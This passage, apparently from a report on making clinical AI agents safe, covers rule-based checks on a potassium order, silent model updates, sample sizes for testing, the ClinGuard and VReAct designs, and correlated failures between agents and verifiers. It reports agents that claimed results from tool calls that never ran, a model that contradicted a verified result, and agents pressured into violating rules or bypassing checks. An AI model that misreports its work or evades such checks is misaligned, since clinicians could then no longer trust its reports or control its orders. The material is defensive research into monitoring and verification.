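The rule about unexplained numbers did especially badly, with a block precision of 24%. It flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented values. Such a rule can be safe when the programmer knows exactly how a report will look, but a language model may answer in a sentence one time and in a numbered list the next.

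Gurram's agents also failed in a way that the monitor's rules didn't cover. Some reported results from tool calls that had never run, in 42.5% of trajectories for the worst model and none for the best. Usually the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the program around it accepted the answer without making the call, so the monitor had no tool response to compare with the answer. Now that engineers know about this failure, they can prevent much of it by making the program reject such answers. One model called tools in 61% of trajectories under Gurram's set-up and 93.5% under a standard tool-calling interface. Lists of known failures are therefore useful for agents too, but a hospital should expect to keep finding new failures after it starts using an agent.

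### A well-formed message is probably a correct one

In ordinary hospital software, a program copies the patient number from the open record into the order. If something goes wrong, the message often has a missing field or a broken format, and the receiving system rejects it. A language model's mistakes, such as the wrong-patient and 400 mEq potassium orders, can be well formed.

Gurram measured the effect of such errors by planting them. He intercepted each agent's first tool call and replaced one value with a wrong but valid one, such as another patient's number or a related drug. He then compared each run with one by the same model on the same task without the planted error. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5).

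Many of those agents made no working tool calls, so the planted error never took effect. In the 376 pairs where the altered run's calls all ran without errors, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 277 tasks the agents had solved without the planted error, they got 186 wrong with it. They rarely caught a response about the wrong patient or city and repeated the call correctly.

The monitor's rule for malformed and failed calls did not help detect the planted errors. It fired on 3.2% of 374 trajectories with a planted error and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one. This was expected, because the altered calls were valid and ran normally.

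Gurram's study shows that checking the format gives almost no protection when an agent chooses a wrong value. It can't show how often agents make this mistake on their own, because Gurram planted the errors. The study is also a preprint by a single researcher, who used older models, simulated tools and prompts that didn't tell the agents which fields each tool required.

A check can't treat every unusual value as an error. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models at temperature 1, ten times each, on 19 office tasks such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the values the agents sent to them. Variation in the sequence was associated with failure, but variation in the values was not, because agents mostly changed search terms, date formats and the wording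 of messages. A check that compared each call with a previous run would block many harmless differences. Very few variations in a dose or a patient number are harmless, so a check needs to treat those fields more strictly than free text.

### Software changes only when someone releases a new version

A hospital usually decides when to update the conventional software it installs. But if its AI agent uses a model on a provider's servers, the provider can change the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or how requests are routed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title phrase for changes that materially affect behavior without public disclosure.

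Of nine companies examined that offer their own models, all exposed versioned or dated model names, and five documented names that customers could pin, which should always refer to the same snapshot of the model. Only two published a central list showing which snapshot each general name currently stood for. DeepSeek has used the general name "deepseek-chat" for several model versions since May 2024. No company published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one in its safety documents. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation within one snapshot but doesn't keep that snapshot in service.

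In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services for changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the response. These probabilities fluctuate even without a change, so the researchers flagged only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year.

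The risk varied a lot between providers. None of the 37 changes appeared in the 19 OpenAI services, while 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The companies that host these models can alter how they run, so the services may be less stable than customers expect. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. A hospital could avoid this problem by running a downloaded model on its own machines, but it would have to maintain them.

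### How many runs a test needs

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs in a row all succeed is

0.9⁸ = 0.43

or 43%. An agent that sounds fairly reliable will therefore fail at least once in eight runs more often than not. The same arithmetic makes a single test weak evidence. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a single test misses it 90% of the time.

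Running the test more times lowers the failure rate a hospital can rule out, but slowly. Suppose a hospital runs the potassium agent 300 times without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. The hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. If the agent places 10,000 orders a month, a 1% failure rate means 100 bad orders.

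| True failure rate | Chance that eight runs all succeed | Runs without failure needed to rule out this rate or worse (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Runs are often not independent, which affects both calculations. A 90% success rate could mean that the agent always succeeds for nine patients in ten and always fails for the tenth. All eight repeats would then succeed for 90% of patients. If 300 runs consist of ten runs for each of 30 patients, and failures depend almost entirely on the patient, the hospital has only about 30 independent observations, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%. A good test therefore needs many patients, with enough repeats of each to expose random failures.

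These bounds also stop applying when the provider changes the model, because the 300 successful runs came from a version that the hospital no longer uses.

### Testing an agent whose behavior can change

A hospital can start by pinning the model version and recording everything else that affects the agent, including its instructions, tools and settings. It can then run each case in a varied set several times and compare the resulting orders field by field. Comparing the agent's written answers would not help, since Yagubyan found that fewer than 5% of final responses matched exactly, even when the tool calls did. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rewording instructions and changing data formats during testing, and suggest that organizations set minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent moves from a pilot into routine use. They would require more of an agent that acts alone than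 of one whose work a person approves.

The tests then have to run again after each change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a model update until it meets set safety and performance standards. This works well for announced updates to pinned models. If an update is silent, the hospital can't refuse it and can only suspend the agent after noticing the change.

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking a model for changes every hour by their method would cost 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative, tried on 131 services, that uses only the model's ordinary output. An alarm from either method would be a reason to rerun the full tests, because a change in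 the first token doesn't show whether the agent's orders have got better or worse.

Hospitals should apply the same discipline to an LLM checker, because its verdict on the same order can also vary between runs and change after an update.

### What a fixed rule still guarantees

A deterministic rule stays predictable even when the agent's outputs vary. If the rule computes the correct potassium dose from a fresh laboratory result and rejects every other dose, it will block a wrong dose such as 400 mEq, however much the agent's proposals change between runs. For requirements that a rule covers completely, this is a strong reason, and the best one, to check the action itself instead of relying on tests of the agent.

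Gurram's scoring program used ordinary code to compare tool calls and answers with known correct results. It disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 trajectories. The correct tool responses supported the program in 16 of these and the annotators in none. But the program had advantages that a check in a hospital seldom has. The tools were simulated, so the program could work out the right answer to each task it scored, while the annotators had seen only vague descriptions of the tasks. Gurram also had to make the program allow for harmless differences in dates, times and units.

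A rule's past detection rate may not hold after an AI system changes, because the rate depends on which errors the system makes. Suppose an agent writes 100 wrong orders, 80 with the wrong dose and 20 for the wrong drug. A rule that catches every wrong dose and nothing else stops 80% of them. After an update, the agent gets better at arithmetic, and only 20 of its next 100 wrong orders have the wrong dose. The same rule still catches every wrong dose, but it now stops only 20% of the wrong orders. Something like this may already happen as models improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to choose among a model's outputs, reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often.

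Letting the agent try again after a blocked proposal can also increase the share of bad orders. Suppose that 20% of its proposals are right, 60% are wrong in ways the rule catches, and 20% are wrong in ways it misses. If blocked orders go to a person, 20% of the agent's first proposals become bad orders. If the agent instead keeps trying until something passes, and its odds stay the same each time, half of the final orders are bad, because the proposals that pass are evenly split between right and wrong.

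Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that repeated attempts can't reduce the probability that an imperfect check passes a wrong answer, which limits the accuracy of resampling however many attempts the model makes. In their programming tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten once they penalized wrong answers that passed. For a drug order, a hospital could reasonably allow one revision and then send the case to a clinician.

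## Which safety requirements can be written as rules

A deterministic rule can guarantee only what someone can state precisely enough to program. "Give 10 mEq for every 0.1 below 3.5" is easier to program than "take care with potassium in frail patients". In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) estimated how many of an agent's safety requirements a programmer could enforce with such rules. They call the rules symbolic guardrails, meaning checks in ordinary code rather than checks by another language model.

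### Benchmarks that never state their rules

Hong and colleagues searched preprints posted between January 2022 and March 2026 to see how researchers define safety when they test agents. They found 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of tool-using agents. In 49 of them, the agent receives no safety requirements and has to guess what the designers consider common sense. Another 19 give only a goal, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the key word. Those 68 benchmarks, 85% of the total, state no requirement that anyone could verify from the agent's actions. Seven others do, and the researchers couldn't classify the remaining five.

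The group also considered reconstructing the missing rules from the benchmarks' expected answers, but those answers often conflicted. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent is expected to refuse on privacy grounds when asked whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions". But it is expected to answer almost the same question when the wording is "after assessing recent discussions", so no single rule fits both cases.

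Five of the seven benchmarks have rules that apply to every task, and all five test agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, and a fixed set of tools. This is encouraging for hospitals that keep their agents' jobs narrow. A pharmacist and a programmer could list most of what might go wrong when an agent can only read laboratory results and order potassium. An agent that runs commands, edits files or operates a whole desktop has far more possible actions to cover.

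### Six kinds of rule

Hong and colleagues collected six kinds of rule from research on agents and ordinary software practice. They used API validation most often, which compares the values in a tool call with other data before the call runs. For the potassium order, the code can check that the order is for the patient in the task and that the dose fits the latest result.

A schema constraint checks only the form of the call. It can require the dose to be a number and the unit to be "mEq", which would stop an order for 40 mg but not one for 400 mEq.

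The researchers use temporal logic to write rules about the order of steps. Such a rule can block the POST request until the agent has retrieved a potassium result for the same patient. This catches a skipped laboratory check, but an agent could retrieve the result, ignore it and still satisfy the rule.

Information-flow rules track where data comes from and restrict where it can go. A hospital could keep other patients' records away from the agent while it works on P001, so it can't base the dose on P010's blood test. It could also reject any dose that came from a number in a patient's message instead of a laboratory result. These rules take more work to build, because the software has to follow each value through the whole run, including through a model that can mix everything it has read into its next output.

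For user confirmation, ordinary code displays the order, "potassium chloride 40 mEq by mouth for P001", and waits for a clinician to press a button. The hospital doesn't rely on the agent for this, since a model may skip this step or treat "let me think about it" as a yes. A response template controls what the clinician reads afterwards. Once the server has stored the order, code fills in a fixed sentence from that record. If the agent never placed the order, the sentence doesn't appear, so the agent can't produce a false confirmation.

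### How many requirements the rules cover

The researchers then sorted the requirements of three benchmarks by whether any of the six kinds of rule could enforce them. The benchmarks simulate an airline service desk, a voice assistant in a car, and a health record. The potassium order comes from the health record benchmark, MedAgentBench.

| Setting | Requirements | Enforceable by a rule | Share |
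|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service desk | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Health record | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of the rules were simple. Interface validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline requirements, 65% of those for the car and 47% of those for the health record. Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, the most demanding techniques, and all five came from the health record.

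The health-record figure is also the least certain. The other two benchmarks came with written policies, but MedAgentBench had none, so the researchers generated one. A language model wrote 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis, also run by a model, produced another 5,138 candidates, which the researchers sampled, merged and split until 38 remained. They then set aside 31 of the combined 88 requirements as out of scope, for example because a requirement concerned the wider computer system or because the model had invented something the tools couldn't do. No clinician helped shape the list, and a hospital's own policy might give a share well above or below 60%. The share also gives a requirement about tone the same weight as one about dose.

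Four kinds of requirement were out of reach for rules:

- **Style.** A medical assistant might have to stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement.
- **No invented information.** Code can compare a reported potassium value with the server's response, but it can't reliably check a sentence about why the potassium is low.
- **Following a procedure in conversation.** Code can require a GET before a POST because both are tool calls. It is much harder to check that the agent asked about kidney disease before it discussed the dose.
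- **Common sense.** The airline policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks", and someone has to judge what counts as asking.

When a safety requirement can't be written as a rule, a hospital can sometimes replace it with a narrower one that can. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". For potassium, a hospital could replace "be careful if the kidneys are failing" with "escalate if the last kidney test was below a set value". That rule is easy to enforce, but it misses a patient whose kidneys have failed since the last test. The hospital could instead keep the original requirement and have an LLM check it, accepting that the LLM will sometimes be wrong.

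### Agents with and without the rules

The group ran agents on all three benchmarks with and without the rules enforced. Every agent had the full policy in its instructions. In the runs without enforcement, the same code checked each tool call and recorded violations but didn't block anything. MedAgentBench had two such versions, one in which the agent wrote its own GET and POST requests and one in which it had eight ready-made tools.

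| Setting and model | Runs with a violation, without rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Health record, GPT-5, own requests | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Health record, GPT-5, eight tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Telling an agent the rules was not enough to make it follow them. GPT-5, the newer model, broke fewer, but it is more than a year old and current models may do better. On 50 extra health-record tasks in which a simulated user tried to talk the agent into a violation, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of runs with the eight tools and 78% with its own requests.

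With the rules switched on, violations fell to zero in every setting. The researchers say this is true by construction, since the same code defines and blocks violations. Task completion is the more informative result. It rose in all five comparisons, although only the gains for the car and for the eight-tool health record were statistically significant. Based on the run records, Hong and colleagues think that blocked agents often used the error message to find a correct alternative. The previous section's warning about retries depends on the agent's odds staying the same on each try, but a message such as "this order is for the wrong patient" should improve them.

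The health-record agent with rules broke none of the programmed requirements but still failed a third of its tasks. A hospital that monitored only rule violations would have detected none of these failures.

Some of those failures may be mistakes that would worry a pharmacist. Of the 34 health-record requirements that rules could enforce, the group built rules for 23. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as which dosage units suit which drugs. A dosage-unit error would be, for example, ordering 40 mg instead of 40 mEq. The group ran each condition once, at about $80 per benchmark run, so the experiment could detect only large effects.

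*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes the same strength and weakness in rule-based checks on robots. In a toy block-stacking task, GPT-4's first plans were valid for only 40 of 100 problems. A program that knows all the rules of the task can keep every invalid plan from the robot, however unreliable the model is. But the program blocks only the violations that its own model of the world can predict, and there is no short, complete list of rules for patients as there is for blocks.

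### Five rules for the potassium order

The following pseudocode shows a possible small set of rules for the example. It uses the four verdicts from the first section (accept, block, revise and escalate). The 12-hour limit is invented for illustration.

```
BEFORE POST /MedicationRequest (potassium chloride, oral)

lab = newest potassium result for task.patient   // the rule's own GET

RULE 1: right patient
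  IF order.patient ≠ task.patient                  → block

RULE 2: the agent looked first
  IF the trajectory has no successful GET
     of potassium for task.patient                 → revise

RULE 3: usable, recent result
  IF lab is missing
     OR lab.status is not final, amended
        or corrected                               → escalate
  IF lab.collected is over 12 hours ago            → escalate

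RULE 4: unit and dose
  IF order.unit ≠ "mEq"                            → revise
  IF lab.value ≥ 3.5                               → block
  right_dose = 10 × (3.5 − lab.value) / 0.1
  IF |order.dose − right_dose| > 0.5               → revise

RULE 5: no second dose on an old result
  IF a potassium MedicationAdministration since
     lab.collected is in progress or completed     → block
  IF another potassium MedicationRequest is active → escalate

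OTHERWISE                                          → accept
```

Small coding choices can make these rules fail. The value of task.patient has to come from the system that assigned the task. If the agent supplied it, an agent that had confused two patients would confirm its own mistake. Rule 4 allows a difference of 0.5 because computers round decimals. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 10 × (3.5 − 3.1) / 0.1 comes out slightly below 40, so a rule that required an exact match would reject the correct order every time.

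The five rules cover six of the seven errors listed in the first section, all but the order that the agent never placed. None of them checks kidney function, so the program, working as written, would approve 40 mEq of potassium for a patient in kidney failure whose level was 3.1. A kidney rule may be missing because nobody thought of it or because people couldn't agree on the threshold.

### What a record's status means

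Rule 5 depends on FHIR's distinction between ordering a drug and giving it, which is easy to miss. A MedicationRequest shows only that someone ordered a drug. The dose a nurse gives appears in a separate record, a MedicationAdministration. If the program treated every order as a dose given, it could withhold potassium from a patient whose earlier order was cancelled. If it looked only for doses, two agents could each order 40 mEq before a nurse gave either. An active order with no recorded dose is ambiguous, so rule 5 sends it to a person.

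AI agents often misread these fields. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) contains 18,000 tasks, built by asking each of 698 questions about several versions of a patient's chart. The charts belong to 225 synthetic patients, and a typical question is whether a patient received a vaccine during the most recent completed visit. The agent must say whether the chart supports the claim, refutes it, contradicts itself or lacks the evidence, and must cite the right records. FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", and "completed" isn't a valid visit status. A test result marked "entered in error" is a mistake in the record and doesn't count as a negative result.

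In the main experiment, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna about the word "finished" in half of the runs. The share of fully correct answers rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. But when the chart lacked the evidence, the share of runs in which the model recognised this fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Without the hint, the model had often failed to find the visit and answered "insufficient evidence", which happened to be right. Once it found the visit, it often misinterpreted the records.

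On edited charts from 74 real, de-identified patients, two models scored about 63% when told what to search for and cite, and 97% and 99% when also given the full list of what each status meant. A list that short and definite belongs in code, which will apply it the same way every time. The programmer still has to write the rule correctly. A rule that looks for "completed" visits, for example, would find none and would fail on every patient without any sign of a fault. Some meanings are also open to dispute. Clinical reviewers recorded concerns about 11 of the 20 cases in one audit, so a hospital may have to settle certain definitions for itself.

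### ClinGuard

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a full system built around such rules. The group, based at Duke University, applied it to the transfer of patients from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which involves referral packets, insurance requirements and replies from outside organizations. An AI agent drafts each step, and a separate program passes the draft through five gates:

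1. The agent has permission to take this step and see this data.
2. Every claim in the draft points to a source in the record.
3. Hospital and insurer policies allow the step, and its prerequisites are in place.
4. The draft is complete and consistent enough to carry out.
5. The step has a risk level, a responsible person and any signature it needs.

The program stops at the first gate that fails. It can approve the draft, return it for revision, veto it or escalate it to a person. ClinGuard replaces vague clinical terms with measurements that can be tested. For example, it can treat a patient's circulation as unstable if the average arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. When the only evidence is free text, another component interprets it and gives a confidence score, and a low score leads to revision or escalation. Unlike the rest of the system, this component isn't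 deterministic, because its output is a probability.

Wu and colleagues tested the gates by planting five kinds of fault in the agent's proposals, including an invented policy number, an outdated copy of the patient's data and a half-finished step reported as complete. They counted a fault as caught only if the right check fired on the faulty version and not on the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in de-identified hospital records. In the synthetic patients, it caught 99% to 100% of four kinds but 56.5% of missing prerequisites, because the originals also lacked a required document, so the check often fired on both versions.

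These rates show that the gates work as designed, but not how many naturally occurring errors ClinGuard would catch, because the researchers derived the faults from the gates' own specification. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the charts lacked screening forms, insurance records and contact details. The tests therefore offer no evidence that ClinGuard lets good proposals through, and a ward would need that evidence before relying on the system.

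Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The checks took about a tenth of a second in transactions that lasted around 25 seconds, and the language model took up most of that time. Access to health records is a bigger problem. The researchers haven't built the connection that would write to a commercial health record, and they note that vendors tightly restrict such access. They plan a randomized trial across Duke's inpatient units, in which the system would at first only draft steps, not carry them out. Three of the five researchers are named as inventors on a pending patent for the method.

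### VReAct

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) propose a more general design, which they haven't tried in medicine. They start from ReAct, a common way to build agents in which a single model chooses each action, reads the result and decides when the work is good enough. VReAct adds checks, each covering one level of the task, which may be a single step, the way the steps fit together or the final answer. A component other than the one that did the work must judge it, and a controller must enforce the verdict. The agent may fail each level only a fixed number of times before it stops and reports where it failed.

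This last condition would be useful on a ward. A nurse can act on the message "Stopped: no usable potassium result for P001", but she has nothing to act on if the agent keeps trying until it runs out of time.

The evidence so far is a pilot of 47 runs on five general-knowledge questions, each of which required several searches. The agents used a small model with 8 billion parameters. Without the checks, they answered no questions and repeated actions until they hit a limit. The best version with checks answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The second run of each question repeated the first, so this amounts to four of five questions. The versions with checks also had simple controls on the agent's loop, including one that stopped it from repeating a search. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might explain why those agents didn't get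 stuck.

One failure in the pilot shows a limit of rules that check only one step at a time. The agent had to identify an explorer from another man's birthplace, then name the explorer's son. It found the birthplace correctly but picked the wrong navigator, and used that name to arrive at James Cook. Each intermediate answer had the right form and appeared in a retrieved document, so every check passed. A check on how the steps fitted together might have caught the error, but the pilot didn't include one.

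Medication orders can fail in the same way. One agent might order 40 mEq of potassium by mouth while another orders a potassium infusion, and each order could satisfy the rules for its own route. Rule 5 above would detect the conflict only because it checks more than the order being placed.

Afoud and Wu also describe a practical way to find missing rules. In one run, the agent submitted a placeholder as its answer, and all seven of the code checks on answers accepted it. An LLM checker caught it, and the developers then needed only three lines of code to catch it every time. During testing, a hospital could likewise run an LLM checker alongside its rules, review what the checker finds, and turn each recurring error into a rule where possible.

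### Binding the verdict to the action

Suppose a rule-based check rejects an order for 400 mEq and notifies the agent. If the agent has credentials to write to the record, it can still place the order. It might do so because it misreads the message, loses track of it during a long task or treats it as advice. The patient could then receive the wrong dose even though the check was correct.

The simplest remedy is to put the rules inside the tool. The function that places orders runs all five rules before it contacts the server, and the agent has no other route to the server. Hong and colleagues wrapped their tools this way. If an agent can send arbitrary POST requests, the rules would need to run where the server receives requests, or the agent could bypass them.

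In ClinGuard's design, the agent can propose actions but has no permission to carry them out. When the gates approve a proposal, the program signs an authorization that contains a hash, a short code computed from the exact content of the action. The connector that writes to the record would act only on a matching authorization. If the program approved 40 mEq of potassium and the order later changed to 400, the hash would no longer match and the connector would refuse the order. An approval worded only as "potassium order for P001 accepted" would cover both doses.

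The verdict should also reach people without passing through the agent. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) shows that a language model can report the opposite of a correct, verified result, and that having code output the result directly removes this risk. An approval screen should therefore take the verdict from the rule program and the order from the server, and show the agent's explanation separately.

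A binding check can also stop work. ClinGuard authorizes nothing if it can't confirm which version of a policy applies or can't write to its log. This is safer when an order is wrong, but it delays correct orders, so staff need a way to order potassium by hand when the checking system is down.

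## When a second check is independent

A check that controls the agent's access to the record can still accept a wrong order. The rate at which it does so is the product of two probabilities:

P(false acceptance) = P(wrong) × P(accept | wrong)

P(wrong) is the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong. P(accept | wrong) is the chance that the check accepts an action, given that the action is wrong.

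Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 drug orders and 500 of them are wrong. A check that misses 10% of wrong orders lets 50 through. Now suppose that half of the 500 errors come from outdated medication lists in patients' records, and that the check relies on the same lists. It misses 80% of those 250 errors and 10% of the other 250:

250 × 0.80 + 250 × 0.10 = 225

The check now misses 45% of the agent's errors, so it lets through four and a half times as many wrong orders. Yet a test that used only errors unrelated to the lists would still show a miss rate of 10%.

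Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. An independent check would be no more likely to go wrong on cases the agent got wrong than on cases it got right. In the example, the check isn't independent because of the shared lists.

### Testing a check on the agent's own errors

A check's miss rate therefore depends on the agent it is checking. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones its own agent tends to make. It cites evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, and concludes that developers must measure how often a checker accepts its own agent's wrong outputs. Researchers can plant errors to test whether a checker can detect a wrong dose, but this doesn't show how often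 the agent gets doses wrong, because the researchers decide how many errors to plant.

A checker may also be more easily persuaded by mistakes it would have made itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two outside sources that are wrong equally often. In its formal model, the receiving model adopts more wrong answers from the source whose errors resemble its own.

To measure how much a model favors its own wrong answers, a hospital has to separate that tendency from leniency, since a lenient checker accepts many wrong answers whoever wrote them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests models on questions about medical images, using only answers known to be wrong. It compares how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models, after adjusting for each checker's leniency and for how convincing each model's errors are.

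Testing a check on real errors takes a lot of clinicians' time. If 5% of orders are wrong, clinicians have to review about 2,000 orders to find 100 wrong ones. If the check missed 10 of those 100, its true miss rate could be from about 5% to 18%. Reviewing only the blocked orders would take less time, but it would never reveal wrong orders that the check accepted.

Developers can try to avoid the review by running the checker several times on the same output and estimating its error rate from how much its verdicts vary. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), this method underestimated the false acceptance rate by 16 to 31 percentage points in all eight set-ups that used Qwen models. The method detects very little when a checker makes the same mistake every time, because the verdicts don't vary.

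### Four ways to be independent

A check can differ from the agent in its evidence, its method, its underlying model, or the people and organizations behind it, and each difference removes a different kind of shared failure.

| What differs | Shared failure it removes | Shared failure it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Both use the same outdated, invented or mistaken information | Both misinterpret correct information |
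| Method | Both make a slip typical of language models | Both start from the same wrong value |
| Model | Both make a mistake specific to one model's training | Both make a mistake common to many models |
| People or organization | Both follow one team's misreading of the requirement | Both follow a misconception common across the field |

**Evidence.** A rule that fetches the potassium result itself can still share a faulty source with the agent, as the mislabelled blood tube showed. The same result may also appear in a doctor's note and a discharge letter, so three sources appear to agree. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that a program which sees only the reports can't distinguish independent confirmation from copies of one source. The checking system therefore needs to record where each value came from. Even then, only a new blood sample would expose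 the wrong label.

New evidence also helps when the agent's own record is incomplete. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that a trajectory may leave out the final state of the system, so a checker limited to the trajectory can judge only what the agent recorded.

Sometimes, however, the agent already has the evidence and hasn't used it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question answering. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The researchers estimate that a separate judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, compared with 43% for rechecking beliefs against the outside world. But a language model made these assessments, and nobody reran the tasks with a judge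 added. Some runs already had a verifier, which reached the same wrong decision from the same inputs.

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) shows how a different method can help. Language models classified suspected cyberattacks using several tools, some of which the researchers had corrupted, and a score indicating which answer to trust. In one version of the system, the models adopted the corrupted answer in 307 of the cases sent for further checking, although the score pointed to the right answer in every one. A fixed rule that used the same score never did. But the rule's advantage depended on a sound score. When the researchers corrupted two tools in the same way, the statistical method behind the score rated the corrupted side as almost certainly reliable.

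*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own work, the work of a model from the same family, and the work of a model from another family. Several studies have tested whether a checker from another family, or at least another company, makes different mistakes, as buyers of AI systems may assume, and the results are mostly discouraging.

**People and organizations.** If one team misreads the hospital's potassium policy and writes instructions for both the agent and its checker, the checker will approve orders that break the policy. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) warns of the same problem when one model writes a procedure, its specification and its test examples, then judges the results, because all of these can inherit the same misunderstanding of the goal. A hospital could reduce this risk by having its own pharmacists write the checker's requirements without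 seeing the vendor's instructions to the agent.

Human reviewers may also be less likely than models to make the same mistakes as each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three older models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors (0 means unrelated, 1 means perfectly matched). It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, forecasting is very different from checking drug orders, and people who work separately can still make the same mistakes.

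### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the specification for a simple anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

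If program i fails on a share pᵢ of tests and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same test is

P(two or more) = 1 − P(none) − P(exactly one)

where P(none) is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The programs were individually very reliable, and all of them succeeded on more than 99% of tests. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independence would have produced about 126 joint failures. They observed 1,255, about ten times as many, including two tests on which eight programs failed together.

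Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both. Several students had misunderstood the same geometry. For example, they forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

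Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that calculations which assume independence can overstate the method's reliability, not that the method never works.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs used the same shortcut. They needed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they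 used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Prompting a model to behave differently seems to do little to stop it from repeating the same mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 mostly older models on 224 problems. Asking the models to reason step by step or find an unconventional solution barely changed which tests the programs failed. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if they had failed independently, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A hospital that uses one model as the agent and again as a checker told to act as a strict pharmacist should therefore expect both to make many of the same mistakes.

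Independence is also hard to prove when failures are rare. If an agent errs once in 1,000 orders and its check misses one error in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one bad order in a million. To confirm that figure directly, a hospital would have to review about three million orders without finding a bad one that the check had wrongly accepted. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish the independence of separately written programs at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need.

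### Shared errors across language models

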